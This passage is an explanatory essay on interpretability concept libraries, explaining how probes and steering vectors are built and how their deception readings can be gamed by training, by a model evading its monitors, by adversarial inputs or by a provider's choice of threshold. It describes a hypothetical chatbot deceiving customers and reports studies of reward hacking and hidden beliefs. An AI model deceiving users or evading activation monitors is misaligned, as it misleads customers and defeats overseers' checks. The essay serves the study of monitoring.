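# Can Interpretability Concept Libraries Be Gamed? Probes, Steering Vectors and the Choice of What to Measure

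## What a concept library is, and what it means to game one

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in between stand for. A concept library is a ready-made set of tools that comes out of this research. Each tool is named after a concept, such as "deception" or "sadness", and is used to detect that concept in a model's internal numbers or to push the model towards or away from it.

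A chatbot's words can be false, and a reading taken inside the model might reveal this when the words alone don't. Developers already use such readings for research and monitoring. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the AI company's summary of its work on models' character traits, suggests that users could benefit too, because a high reading for sycophancy means the model may not be giving them a straight answer.

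Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot with a panel beside each answer. A customer asks whether there is a cheaper fare. The model's instructions list one, but the chatbot replies that there is none, and the panel reads "Deception: low". The instrument behind the panel may simply be inaccurate, or it may have been gamed, meaning that a person or a training process caused it to give a low reading.

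HatCat's *Fractal Transparency Web*, the manifesto of an open-source interpretability project, accepts that anyone can learn to evade one set of instruments. As a remedy, it invites outsiders to build their own, arguing that each additional set makes hiding harder. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the instruments are, and they are simpler than their names suggest.

### Activations and directions

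Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is the model's internal state at that point. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a chain in which each block of the network computes new activations from those of the previous layer, and a last step converts the final layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. In Llama-1B, a small open model, each activation holds 2,048 numbers, according to the documentation of *steerkit*, a software package for building probes and steering vectors. In Qwen-1.5B, another small model, each holds 1,536.

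Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, 2,048 numbers mark a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the same arithmetic applies. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that the further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak".

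How far the hypothesis holds is still an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak form, but a success with one concept in one model is no evidence about other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that every such claim should specify the model, layer, definition of the concept and test set.

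One of the cases they recount shows why the definition belongs on that list. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then trained classifiers to read the state of the board from its activations. The classifiers were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time when the labels were "black stone" and "white stone", and 99 per cent of the time when they were "my stone" and "your stone". The model had represented the board all along, but with a concept the researchers had not thought of at first. Nobody knows in advance whether a travel company's definition of "deception" would match a concept the model uses.

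### Probes, steering vectors and features

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on labelled examples to tell from activations whether a concept is present. The simplest recipe needs only averages. Collect texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

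The result, v, is a direction that points from "absent" to "present". Let m be the midpoint between the two averages. The score of a new activation h is then

score = v · (h − m)

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A score above zero puts h on the "present" side of the midpoint.

Suppose activations had just two numbers, and the deceptive examples average (3, 1) while the honest ones average (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0) and m = (2, 1). When the chatbot answers the customer, its activation is (2.5, 4). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.5, 3), and the score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1. That is above zero, so the probe classifies deception as present. The activation's second number, 4, is far from the 1 in both averages, but it doesn't affect the score. Because the averages are equal in that position, v is zero there, so this probe doesn't measure whatever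 the second number tracks.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes from this difference of means, using simple true and false statements such as claims about which country a city is in. They also describe a weakness in logistic regression, a more common way to train a probe. It can tilt the probe away from the intended direction to reduce interference from other features. Two competent people using different methods can therefore get different probes from the same data.

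A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to the activations while the model runs, to make a concept stronger or weaker in its behaviour. Often it is the same v:

steered activation = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, for character traits, a negative α suppresses the trait. In the example, α = −1 moves (2.5, 4) to (0.5, 4), and the score drops from 1 to −3. Beaglehole and colleagues note that suitable values of α vary by concept and model.

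The drop in the score was certain before anyone ran the model, because adding αv changes the score by α times v · v, here 4α, whatever v stands for. Researchers have to read the output to find out what the chatbot then tells the customer. Anthropic did this for its persona vectors. When it added the "evil" vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts, and when it added the "hallucination" vector, they began to make things up.

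Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can only find a concept that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to collect examples. Steering vectors have the same limit. The main alternative, the sparse autoencoder, learns its features without labels. It is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent more concepts in an activation than the activation has dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these directions. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, and learns to rebuild the original activation from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction, and people (or another AI model) look at the texts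 that activate a feature and then name it.

So people still have to name the concepts, only later, and the concept they want may not be there. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text had one. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods. Most builders who need a library to contain "deception" would use a probe.

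"Lens" serves here as the general word for any tool that turns activations into something a person can read, probes and autoencoder features included.

### How a library gets made

Making a library begins with a concept set, the list of concepts someone chooses to look for before any lens exists. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes each step Anthropic's researchers took to make an emotion library for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning with 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". The researchers say that the same method would work for many other concepts, such as hunger or physical soreness, and that they chose emotions because these seem to shape an assistant's behaviour often. That reason is sensible, but it is one team's judgement. At the travel company, someone decides that the panel will have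 a reading for "deception" and perhaps not one for "sales pressure".

The examples come next, and in practice they define the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which made 1,200 per emotion and about 205,000 in all. People read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the right feeling was there. The library's notion of "desperate" therefore comes mostly from the model, with a light human check. Anthropic's persona pipeline automates more of the process. A person supplies a trait's name and a short description, and the pipeline generates prompts that draw out the trait and its opposite, so whoever writes the description largely determines what the concept means.

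It is easy to collect the wrong examples of deception. A model that states a falsehood may be deceiving or mistaken, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) finds that earlier honesty benchmarks often mixed the two. A probe trained on such a mixture is labeled "deception" but detects falsehoods in general, or the model's uncertainty.

Then someone trains the concept vectors, which involves choices that users don't see. For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations from the fiftieth token of each story onward, when the emotion should have become apparent, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Things unrelated to emotion could still affect the readings, so they recorded activations on neutral text, found the main directions of variation there (enough to account for half of it), and removed those directions from the vectors. They took most of their readings at one layer,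 about two-thirds of the way through the model. Training needs little data by the standards of the field. Beaglehole and colleagues' method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

Each lens or steering vector is specific to one model. A direction of 2,048 numbers can't be used in a model whose activations have 1,536, and even when the sizes match, two models have learned different representations, according to the *steerkit* documentation. A concept library is therefore a concept set plus the lenses or steering vectors for a particular model. HatCat, for example, publishes its concept packs separately from the lens packs that people train from them. When the travel company switches to a newer model, it can keep its definition of deception, but someone has to train the probe again.

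A probe gives a score, but a panel shows a word, so someone must set the threshold at which the word appears. The two-dimensional example used zero, but any number will do, and the choice can matter more than the quality of the probe. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, replayed recorded runs by Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe for falsification to that model's activations. The probe ranked cases very well, with an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one) of 0.979. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms to 1 per cent reduced this to 18.9 per cent, a loss of two-thirds of the detections with the same probe.

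*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also distinguishes what a probe can detect from what an alarm rule must achieve, and finds that across four detection targets, factors such as calibration changed the conclusion suggested by AUROC alone. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on separate validation data, with the most weight on false alarms. Attackers' requests look much like the everyday questions of programmers and security staff, so an overly sensitive detector would flag many innocent people. False alarms could also undermine a travel company's panel, because customers who see "Deception: high" beside honest answers will soon stop looking at it.

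The last step is choosing which lenses to display and what to call them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and found that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when it was in effect trained to detect lies. In the cheap fare example, the chatbot could have misled the customer without quite lying by answering "Our fares start at the price shown on the page" when the page left out the cheaper fare.

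The provider is whoever chooses the lenses and shows their readings to others, and is often also the model's developer. The default set is the library that users get unless they choose or build another. Several people may help make it. At the travel company, an AI developer might supply the model and the probe, while the company's staff set the threshold and write the panel's wording. The customer sees a single word that all of them helped produce.

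### What counts as gaming

Gaming means changing a lens's reading, or choosing which reading to show, so that it looks better while the behaviour it stands for does not improve. Gaming does not require intent, because a training process has no intentions and can still produce this result. A gamed reading looks good because a person or a process favoured good-looking readings. If deception readings fall because the chatbot has begun to mention the cheaper fare, that is an improvement, even if somebody was watching the panel.

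Many wrong readings are honest errors. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes one. The post had built a vector for "automated grader" by contrasting prompts that announced grading by a script with prompts that announced grading by a person. But the script was going to check whether the answer was correct, while the person was going to rate how good it was, so the vector may have mixed who does the grading with what earns the grade. Nobody gained from this error. It was a failure of validity, which is the degree to which a reading tracks the concept on its label rather than something that accompanies it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that occur together with the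 concept in those examples.

The two-dimensional example can reproduce it. Suppose whoever wrote the deceptive examples set them all in spy stories, and the second number tracks fiction. The deceptive average is now (3, 3), and the honest one is still (1, 1). That gives v = (2, 2) and m = (2, 2). An honest bedtime story with the activation (1, 4) scores 2 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 2, so the probe classifies it as deceptive. The original probe would have given it −2. If ten people each trained a probe on the same spy stories, all ten probes would make this mistake. This is a shared failure, a case that several lenses get wrong for the same reason. Shared failures are directly relevant to the hope behind HatCat that more lenses mean more safety.

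A gap in coverage is a different problem. Coverage is the share of what matters about a model's behaviour that a concept set has a lens for. Suppose the second number would track sales pressure, but the company never asked for that lens. The chatbot could then hurry customers into buying while making only accurate statements, and "Deception: low" would be correct. Such a gap is usually an oversight or a matter of cost. It becomes gaming when someone drops the lens because its readings were embarrassing, but an outsider couldn't tell from the panel which had happened.

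Users can also misread a lens that works. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is currently relevant to the text, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how anyone feels, including the AI assistant. When a user writes that a dog has died, the "sad" reading rises just before the reply. Someone who saw "Sadness: high" on a panel might well conclude that the chatbot is unhappy, but the vector is not evidence of that. With deception, the likely mistake is to assume that a low reading means the answer is true. A chatbot that quotes wrong fares because its price list is outdated isn't deceiving anyone, so even a perfect deception probe would read low.

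These categories overlap, most of all in the choice of threshold. Raising it is ordinary engineering if the aim is to spare customers false alarms, but gaming if the reason is that the panel was putting customers off the chatbot. The chosen threshold may be the same in both cases, and the reason usually exists only in someone's head or in an internal document. An outsider who wants to tell the two apart therefore needs the measured rates of misses and false alarms at several thresholds, like those *AgentDecept* published.

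### Who can do it

Training can game a concept library. Developers adjust a model's internal weights over many rounds to raise some measure of success. If that measure rewards low deception readings, the model can earn the reward either by no longer misleading customers or by misleading them with different activations. In the example, a shift from (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4) lowers the score from 1 to −1 while the customer still hears that there is no cheaper fare. Choosing among finished models by their readings can have the same effect without any training on the lens. Developers already use concept vectors in training in other ways. Anthropic, for example, used its persona vectors to identify training data likely to make a model more sycophantic.

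The model itself might game the library if it could recognise that a lens was reading its activations and alter them in response. This is the most speculative source of gaming. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post on the related worry that models will learn to resist steering, argues that models' awareness of being under evaluation went from first signs to a serious problem in about a year and a half, and that resistance to steering could grow as fast. The post relies mostly on this analogy, so its call for better experiments on larger models is fair.

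Outsiders can game a concept library in two ways. The first, for which the evidence is firmer, is to write inputs that get a bad request past a lens. Kramár and colleagues built probes good enough for Google to deploy in Gemini, yet they report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The second is to contribute lenses to a library that accepts them. A "deception" probe whose training examples leave out every case of concealed prices would look sound in most tests, and it would benefit a travel company that conceals prices. This is a risk for any public collection, including HatCat's and platforms such as Neuronpedia, where people browse and label model features.

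The provider can game the panel more easily, without touching the model, by picking the examples, moving the threshold, renaming the reading or leaving a lens off the panel. If it raises the threshold from 0 to 1.5, the customer's answer, which scored 1, comes out as "low". Checking a provider's readings requires access to the activations, which developers of closed models do not usually give. When UC San Diego announced later work by Beaglehole and Mikhail Belkin on steering and monitoring, it noted that the researchers had been unable to test their approach on closed commercial models such as Claude. If the travel company's chatbot runs on a closed model, a customer who doubts the panel cannot train a second probe to compare with it.

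## Whether a probe measures the concept on its label

A customer who cannot train a second probe has to trust the first one's label. By putting the word "Deception" on its panel, the travel company claims that its probe separates the deceptive examples in its training data from the honest ones. It also claims that the probe works on text unlike those examples, such as real conversations about fares. Many customers will also assume that the chatbot uses what the probe measures to produce its answers.

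None of these claims implies the next. A probe can separate its examples using an incidental feature of how they were written, and then fail on all other texts. It can also be correct on every text tested while tracking something that has no influence on the model's answer. There is much stronger evidence that probes separate their examples than there is for the other claims.

### Telling the examples apart

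*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for simple probes. It compared methods of detecting and steering concepts in two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each test setting. Each concept had only 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained the concept. At less than $0.00006 an example, the data for one concept cost under a cent. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, even though the concept list came from descriptions of autoencoder features.

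The test included hard cases that the training data did not. For each concept, the researchers looked for related words with more than one meaning and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that used a different meaning. If the concept were river banks, a hard case would be a text about a bank that lends money. In the training data, GPT-4o-mini had written the examples with the concept and the Gemma model had written those without it, so a probe could have separated them partly by style. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard cases, so a probe that relied on style would have wrongly detected the concept in them.

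These concepts, though, are by design ones that a writer can put into a text on request, and anyone can check whether a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Lies are harder to label. A chatbot that says "There is no cheaper fare" may be lying or may simply have an old price list, so somebody has to find out what the model believes. Anthropic's alignment researchers asked a model a question in a neutral setting and then again under pressure, for example with a threat or a role to play, and compared the answers. They followed up with "Are you sure?" to see whether the model would stand by its answer. The resulting labels depend on the assumption that the neutral answer was sincere.

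A probe can also score well on a model that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of its brain as predicting the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and some came out positive by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in language models. The researchers took BERT, an early language model, replaced everything it had learned with random numbers, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the activations still did better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

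Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. A network with random weights scrambles its input but does not erase it. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which is which. For this reason, the paper proposes a tougher comparison than guessing. Train the same kind of probe on B copies of the model with random weights, and let k be the number of copies on which it scores at least as well as on the real model. Then

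p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

estimates how often a score this good would turn up if the model's training had contributed nothing. With 100 copies and none as good as the real model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 copies do as well, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the score is no evidence that the model learned the concept. Twenty copies are enough to get just below the conventional limit of 0.05.

When the researchers ran this test on sentiment with 100 random copies of BERT, probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The researchers also used a probe on a small model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using only the input to the first layer, the probe accounted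 for about 45 per cent of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The real layers did better than that, so the model had learned some geography, though less than the raw score suggests.

These models are small and old, and a current one would probably do much better on sentiment. The result matters for concept libraries because it implies that random guessing is not a sufficient baseline. A provider that advertises 80 per cent accuracy against 50 per cent for random guessing has left out the same probe's score on a randomised copy of the model, which might be 55 or 78 per cent. The check doesn't require retraining the model, so the computation involved is a poor excuse for skipping it.

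### What else the examples share

The earlier spy-story probe, with v = (2, 2) and m = (2, 2), would pass this test easily, because a trained model represents fiction far better than a random one does. Yet it classified an honest bedtime story at (1, 4) as deceptive. Similarly, if the deceptive training examples were all formal letters and the honest ones were all casual chat, a probe could classify a truthful letter from a bank as deceptive.

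The spy-story probe also misses deception. Suppose the chatbot denies the cheaper fare in one plain sentence, with the activation (3, 0). The first number is as high as in the average deceptive example, but the score is 2 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −2, and the panel shows "low". Test examples from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because the probe separates deceptive spy stories from honest plain texts well.

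Adding the missing combinations fixes this. If deceptive plain texts average (3, 1), honest spy stories average (1, 3), and there are equal numbers of all four kinds, the deceptive average becomes (3, 2) and the honest average becomes (1, 2), so v = (2, 0) and m = (2, 2). The bedtime story then scores −2 and the plain denial scores 2, both correct. But someone has to think of every way the deceptive and honest texts might differ, including whether they are fiction, how formal or long they are, and what they are about.

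*Rift* (2026) concedes that its probe for detecting lies may have learned an answer template instead. The researchers collected honest and false answers from a small Qwen model to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. A probe trained only on geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history, and the other combinations worked as well. But the answers followed the same template in all three subjects, so only the topic changed between training and test. A stricter test would be to train the probe on one form of deception and try it on another.

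*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), by Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues, found the same problem in a network that recognises scenes in photographs. The researchers named each neuron after the labelled concept that best matched its activity, first using one public picture collection, ADE20k, and then another, Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly in both, 69 got radically different names. One was named "bathtub" using ADE20k and "cat" using Pascal, and another was named "pool table" and then "airplane". Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their named concepts, so most of the mismatches can't be explained by neurons that respond to two things.

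The contents of the pictures explain part of this. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on the bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept vectors on each collection. The two vectors for a concept predicted it well but were generally not very similar. So a good score on one's own examples does not show which of several directions one has found.

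Researchers compare two directions with the cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the spy-story vector (2, 2) and the corrected one (2, 0), it is about 0.71. *The kinematics of factual commitment in Llama 3.1 8B*, a LessWrong post, reports a cosine of −0.12 between two "truth" directions in the same model. One came from standard sets of factual statements and the other from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions. The cosine was negative in all 1,000 resamplings of the data.

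This result comes from one post about one model, and −0.12 means the directions are nearly unrelated, not opposite. Both directions may still be sound, because people use the word "truth" for both knowing facts and resisting popular myths, which are different things. Two providers could each offer a "truth" probe that scores very well on its own data, and the two probes' readings might hardly agree.

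### New kinds of text

The obvious way to check whether a deception probe has learned deception is to test it on another kind of deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this test on five probes. In their training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical character for character, and hidden instructions at the start of the conversation determined which label an answer got. On new examples of the same kind, three probes reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000, and the worst reached 0.948.

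The researchers then tested the probes on two other collections. Four of the five stayed above 0.95 on AI Liar, but the best reached only 0.706 on Roleplaying, where guessing gives 0.5. They suggest that AI Liar resembles the training data because the deception again depends on the context, whereas in Roleplaying it depends on what the answer says. This is plausible, because if honest and deceptive answers are identical, a probe can learn only from the instructions' effect on the activations, which may reflect little more than being told to lie. At the travel company, such a probe might work well if the instructions told the chatbot to hide the cheaper fare, and poorly if the chatbot had learned to hide it in training.

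When the researchers pooled both new collections, the best score was 0.722. This is closer to what a customer would get than the score on either collection alone, because a panel applies a single threshold to every conversation.

Probes may work better on larger models. A probe that the research organisation Apollo trained on Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.964 on Roleplaying, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives model size as a plausible reason for the gap. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute had already tested this idea on a larger scale. In *Did you lie?*, they ran four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

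That result covers only lies the models were prompted to tell, and chatbots can also lie unprompted. Cooney and colleagues also built 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradict what the models say, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these models, as did a detector based on the probabilities the model assigns to words. A fourth detector, another AI that judges the written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers). Some of its advantage came from the researchers' choice to select beliefs that show up in the reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

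They also point out that many earlier models that researchers had trained to lie didn't demonstrably believe the opposite of what they said. A probe that read "honest" on such a model may have been right, so sceptics of probes should be cautious too.

*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, has more encouraging results for a different concept. It concerns AI agents that get a high score by cheating, for instance by copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem. Goodfire found a direction for this by taking the difference of means on simple made-up code examples. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages with the highest readings. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be very fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that was meant to turn aerial photographs into maps but cheated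 by hiding information in the image.

Neither passage is code, so a probe that had only learned some quirk of the coding examples would be unlikely to pick them out. This is better evidence that the probe measures the concept on its label than a high score on more coding examples would be. But a list of the passages with the highest readings shows only what the probe responds to most. It leaves out passages near the threshold, where a monitor makes most of its mistakes, and passages where the probe missed the concept.

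Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cheating that monitors of the agents' written reasoning miss. How useful the probes are to someone else depends on their error rates and on how common cheating is. Across three leading open models and three benchmarks, Goodfire found cheating in 50 to 96 per cent of runs. At the top of that range, a probe that flagged every run would be right 96 per cent of the time. A hypothetical probe that catches 90 per cent of cheating and falsely flags 5 per cent of clean runs would raise 864 correct alarms and 2 false ones in 1,000 runs with 960 cases of cheating, but 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones in 1,000 runs with 10 cases.

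### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations in activations and not causes. To find out whether a model depends on a direction, researchers can delete it while the model runs and see what happens to the output. A common way is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

For the original deception probe, v is (2, 0), and the chatbot's activation h was (2.5, 4). Since h · v is 5 and v · v is 4, the calculation subtracts 1.25 × (2, 0) and leaves (0, 4). This removes whatever the model had stored along the probe's direction. If the chatbot still denies the cheaper fare exactly as before, the denial apparently didn't depend on that direction.

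Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, ran a test of this kind on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. Ghosh asked them to answer as a European scholar living in 1500 and presented falsehoods that people believed at the time. The models affirmed 3 to 6 per cent of these without the persona and 41 to 89 per cent with it. Truth probe readings also shifted towards "true" with the persona. The persona may change what the models represent as true, and the answers may follow from that, but these results alone don't establish either.

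But when Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by only 0 to 13 per cent. If a model affirmed 60 per cent of the falsehoods with the persona and 5 per cent without it, even the largest reduction would leave it affirming about 53 per cent. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated strongly with the answers, at 0.82 to 0.94, yet it accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

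*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), another study of role-play, found instead that taking on a character mostly changed what models said and had little effect on the truth readings. The readings were still somewhat higher for falsehoods that people in the character's era believed than for falsehoods on the same topics that they didn't. To rule out that the truth probe was only tracking what the character would say, the researchers trained a separate probe to tell these two kinds of falsehood apart. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's.

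The studies differ on how far a persona moves the probe's reading, but both show something more important, that the probe did not measure what decided the answer. In one, the answers changed while the readings barely did, and in the other both changed but the answers hardly depended on the probe's direction. Role-play is unusual, though a company that gives its chatbot a name and a cheerful personality is already having it role-play to some extent.

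*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of how removal tests can miss a component that a model uses. A tiny model receives a 0 or a 1, copies it to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either place holds a 1. A probe on A reads the input perfectly. Deleting A by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still has the copy. Deleting only B doesn't change it either, so a researcher who tried each in turn could conclude that neither matters. But if the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, which shows that the model does use A.

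Large models have many such spares, which could explain some of Ghosh's small percentages. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* mentions a 2023 experiment in which researchers made models more truthful by pushing their activations along a truth direction, which suggests that the direction matters at least sometimes. A provider would therefore need to try both removing a direction and pushing along it before saying whether the model uses it.

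A probe that reliably tracks deception is useful to the travel company even if the chatbot doesn't depend on the direction the probe reads, just as a barometer is useful without causing storms. Whether the chatbot depends on that direction matters once something pushes the reading down, such as a training process that rewards low readings. If the chatbot needs the direction in order to deceive, lowering the reading is likely to disturb the deception too. If it doesn't, the reading can fall without any change in what the customer hears.

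## Whether a steering vector changes only the concept it is named for

A reading can fall while the chatbot keeps misleading customers, so the travel company might try to change the chatbot directly. Suppose it replaces the panel with a slider called "Honesty". The slider sets α, the strength at which the software adds a steering vector to the chatbot's activations.

Unlike most sliders on stereos and photo editors, steering vectors often change more than the concept they are named for, or combine in unexpected ways. A customer who moves the honesty slider from 2 to 4 will expect more honesty, with no change to the chatbot's manners or its grasp of fares. If the customer also turns up a "Brevity" slider, they will expect short, honest answers.

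### Turning up the strength

The linear representation hypothesis includes the expectation that adding more of a vector gives more of the trait, which some interpretability researchers call "intensity as scaling". Hewitt (2026) constructed a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by training a single vector together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered a language model towards a different task and not towards the other three. One task was to write replies with a negative tone. A slider built on this vector would make the chatbot's replies negative at one setting and make it do something unrelated at another.

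This is possible because the layers after the steered one transform the addition instead of passing it along unchanged. In the earlier example, the deception vector was v = (2, 0) and the chatbot's activation was (2.5, 4). Adding the vector at strengths of 1, 2 and 4 raises the activation's first number to 4.5, 6.5 and 10.5. If one unit in a later layer makes the chatbot apologise whenever that number exceeds 6, and another cancels the apology above 10, the chatbot apologises at strength 2 but not at 1 or 4. A real model has many thousands of units, so stranger patterns are possible.

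But Hewitt deliberately searched for a vector that would have four different effects at different strengths. The search used gradient descent, which adjusts the vector's numbers in small steps to make the wanted replies more probable, with a penalty for disturbing the model too much. Ordinary steering vectors, computed as a difference between average activations, are not optimised to do this, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often their effects change with strength. Hewitt anticipates the objection that the optimised vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations are odd objects too and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural". Hewitt also grants that some directions may be truly linear.

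That reply is effective against people who treat linearity as settled. But the travel company still can't tell from it whether its own honesty vector works as intended, so it would have to test the slider at every setting it offers. Someone could also use a similar construction to cheat, by training a vector that increases honesty at the strength reviewers are likely to test and does something else at the strength customers use.

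Even an ordinary vector can change other concepts at high strengths. With α = −10, the activation (2.5, 4) becomes (−17.5, 4), and its length grows from about 4.7 to about 18. Most language models rescale activations to a standard length before computing with them. Rescaling this activation to its original length gives roughly (−4.6, 1.1). The second number has dropped from 4 to about 1, although the vector has a zero in that position. If that number represented the customer's destination, the chatbot may no longer use it correctly.

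*A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a LessWrong post, proposes replacing the single steering strength with two settings, one for how far the activation turns towards the concept and one for its length. Some newer methods only turn the activation, without changing its length. This avoids activations of a size the model never normally produces, but a large enough turn still displaces the other information in the activation.

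### Side effects, and effects on the wrong thing

*AXBENCH*, the benchmark that found simple probes so good at detecting concepts, also tested steering, with a score that penalises side effects. An AI judge rates each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), how well it relates to the user's instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

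score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent reply that is full of the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2, which have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried several steering strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the best one on the other half, so every method got some tuning.

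Asking the model to include the concept worked better than every steering method. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, came next. Of the methods that work on activations, the only one competitive with these was introduced by Wu and colleagues, and it trains a single direction for both detection and steering. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection but lagged behind at steering, and sparse autoencoder features did worse still. A direction that is good for detecting a concept can therefore be mediocre for changing it, so a company that has validated a deception probe can't assume that the same vector will work well for adjusting the model's honesty.

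Hewitt cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which vectors trained by gradient descent steered better than differences of means and damaged the quality of the text less. That work compares kinds of vector, so it doesn't overturn the result for prompting. *AXBENCH* also used small models, and larger ones follow instructions better, which should help prompting. The travel company would probably do best to write "mention the cheapest fare" in the chatbot's instructions, although users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore a written instruction.

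Before *AXBENCH*, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had concluded that the vectors of the time were "not a panacea" and needed more work before they would reliably produce the intended behaviour in new settings. Their reliability is most in doubt when the aim is behaviour that the model doesn't normally show, and people usually steer a model to get such behaviour.

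A vector can also be effective at changing something other than the concept it is named for. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models as they filled in two questionnaires about their appetite for risk and made choices in two risk-taking tasks. The researchers kept the questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations and applied the same vector at the same strength in both. They compared nine ways of making the vector.

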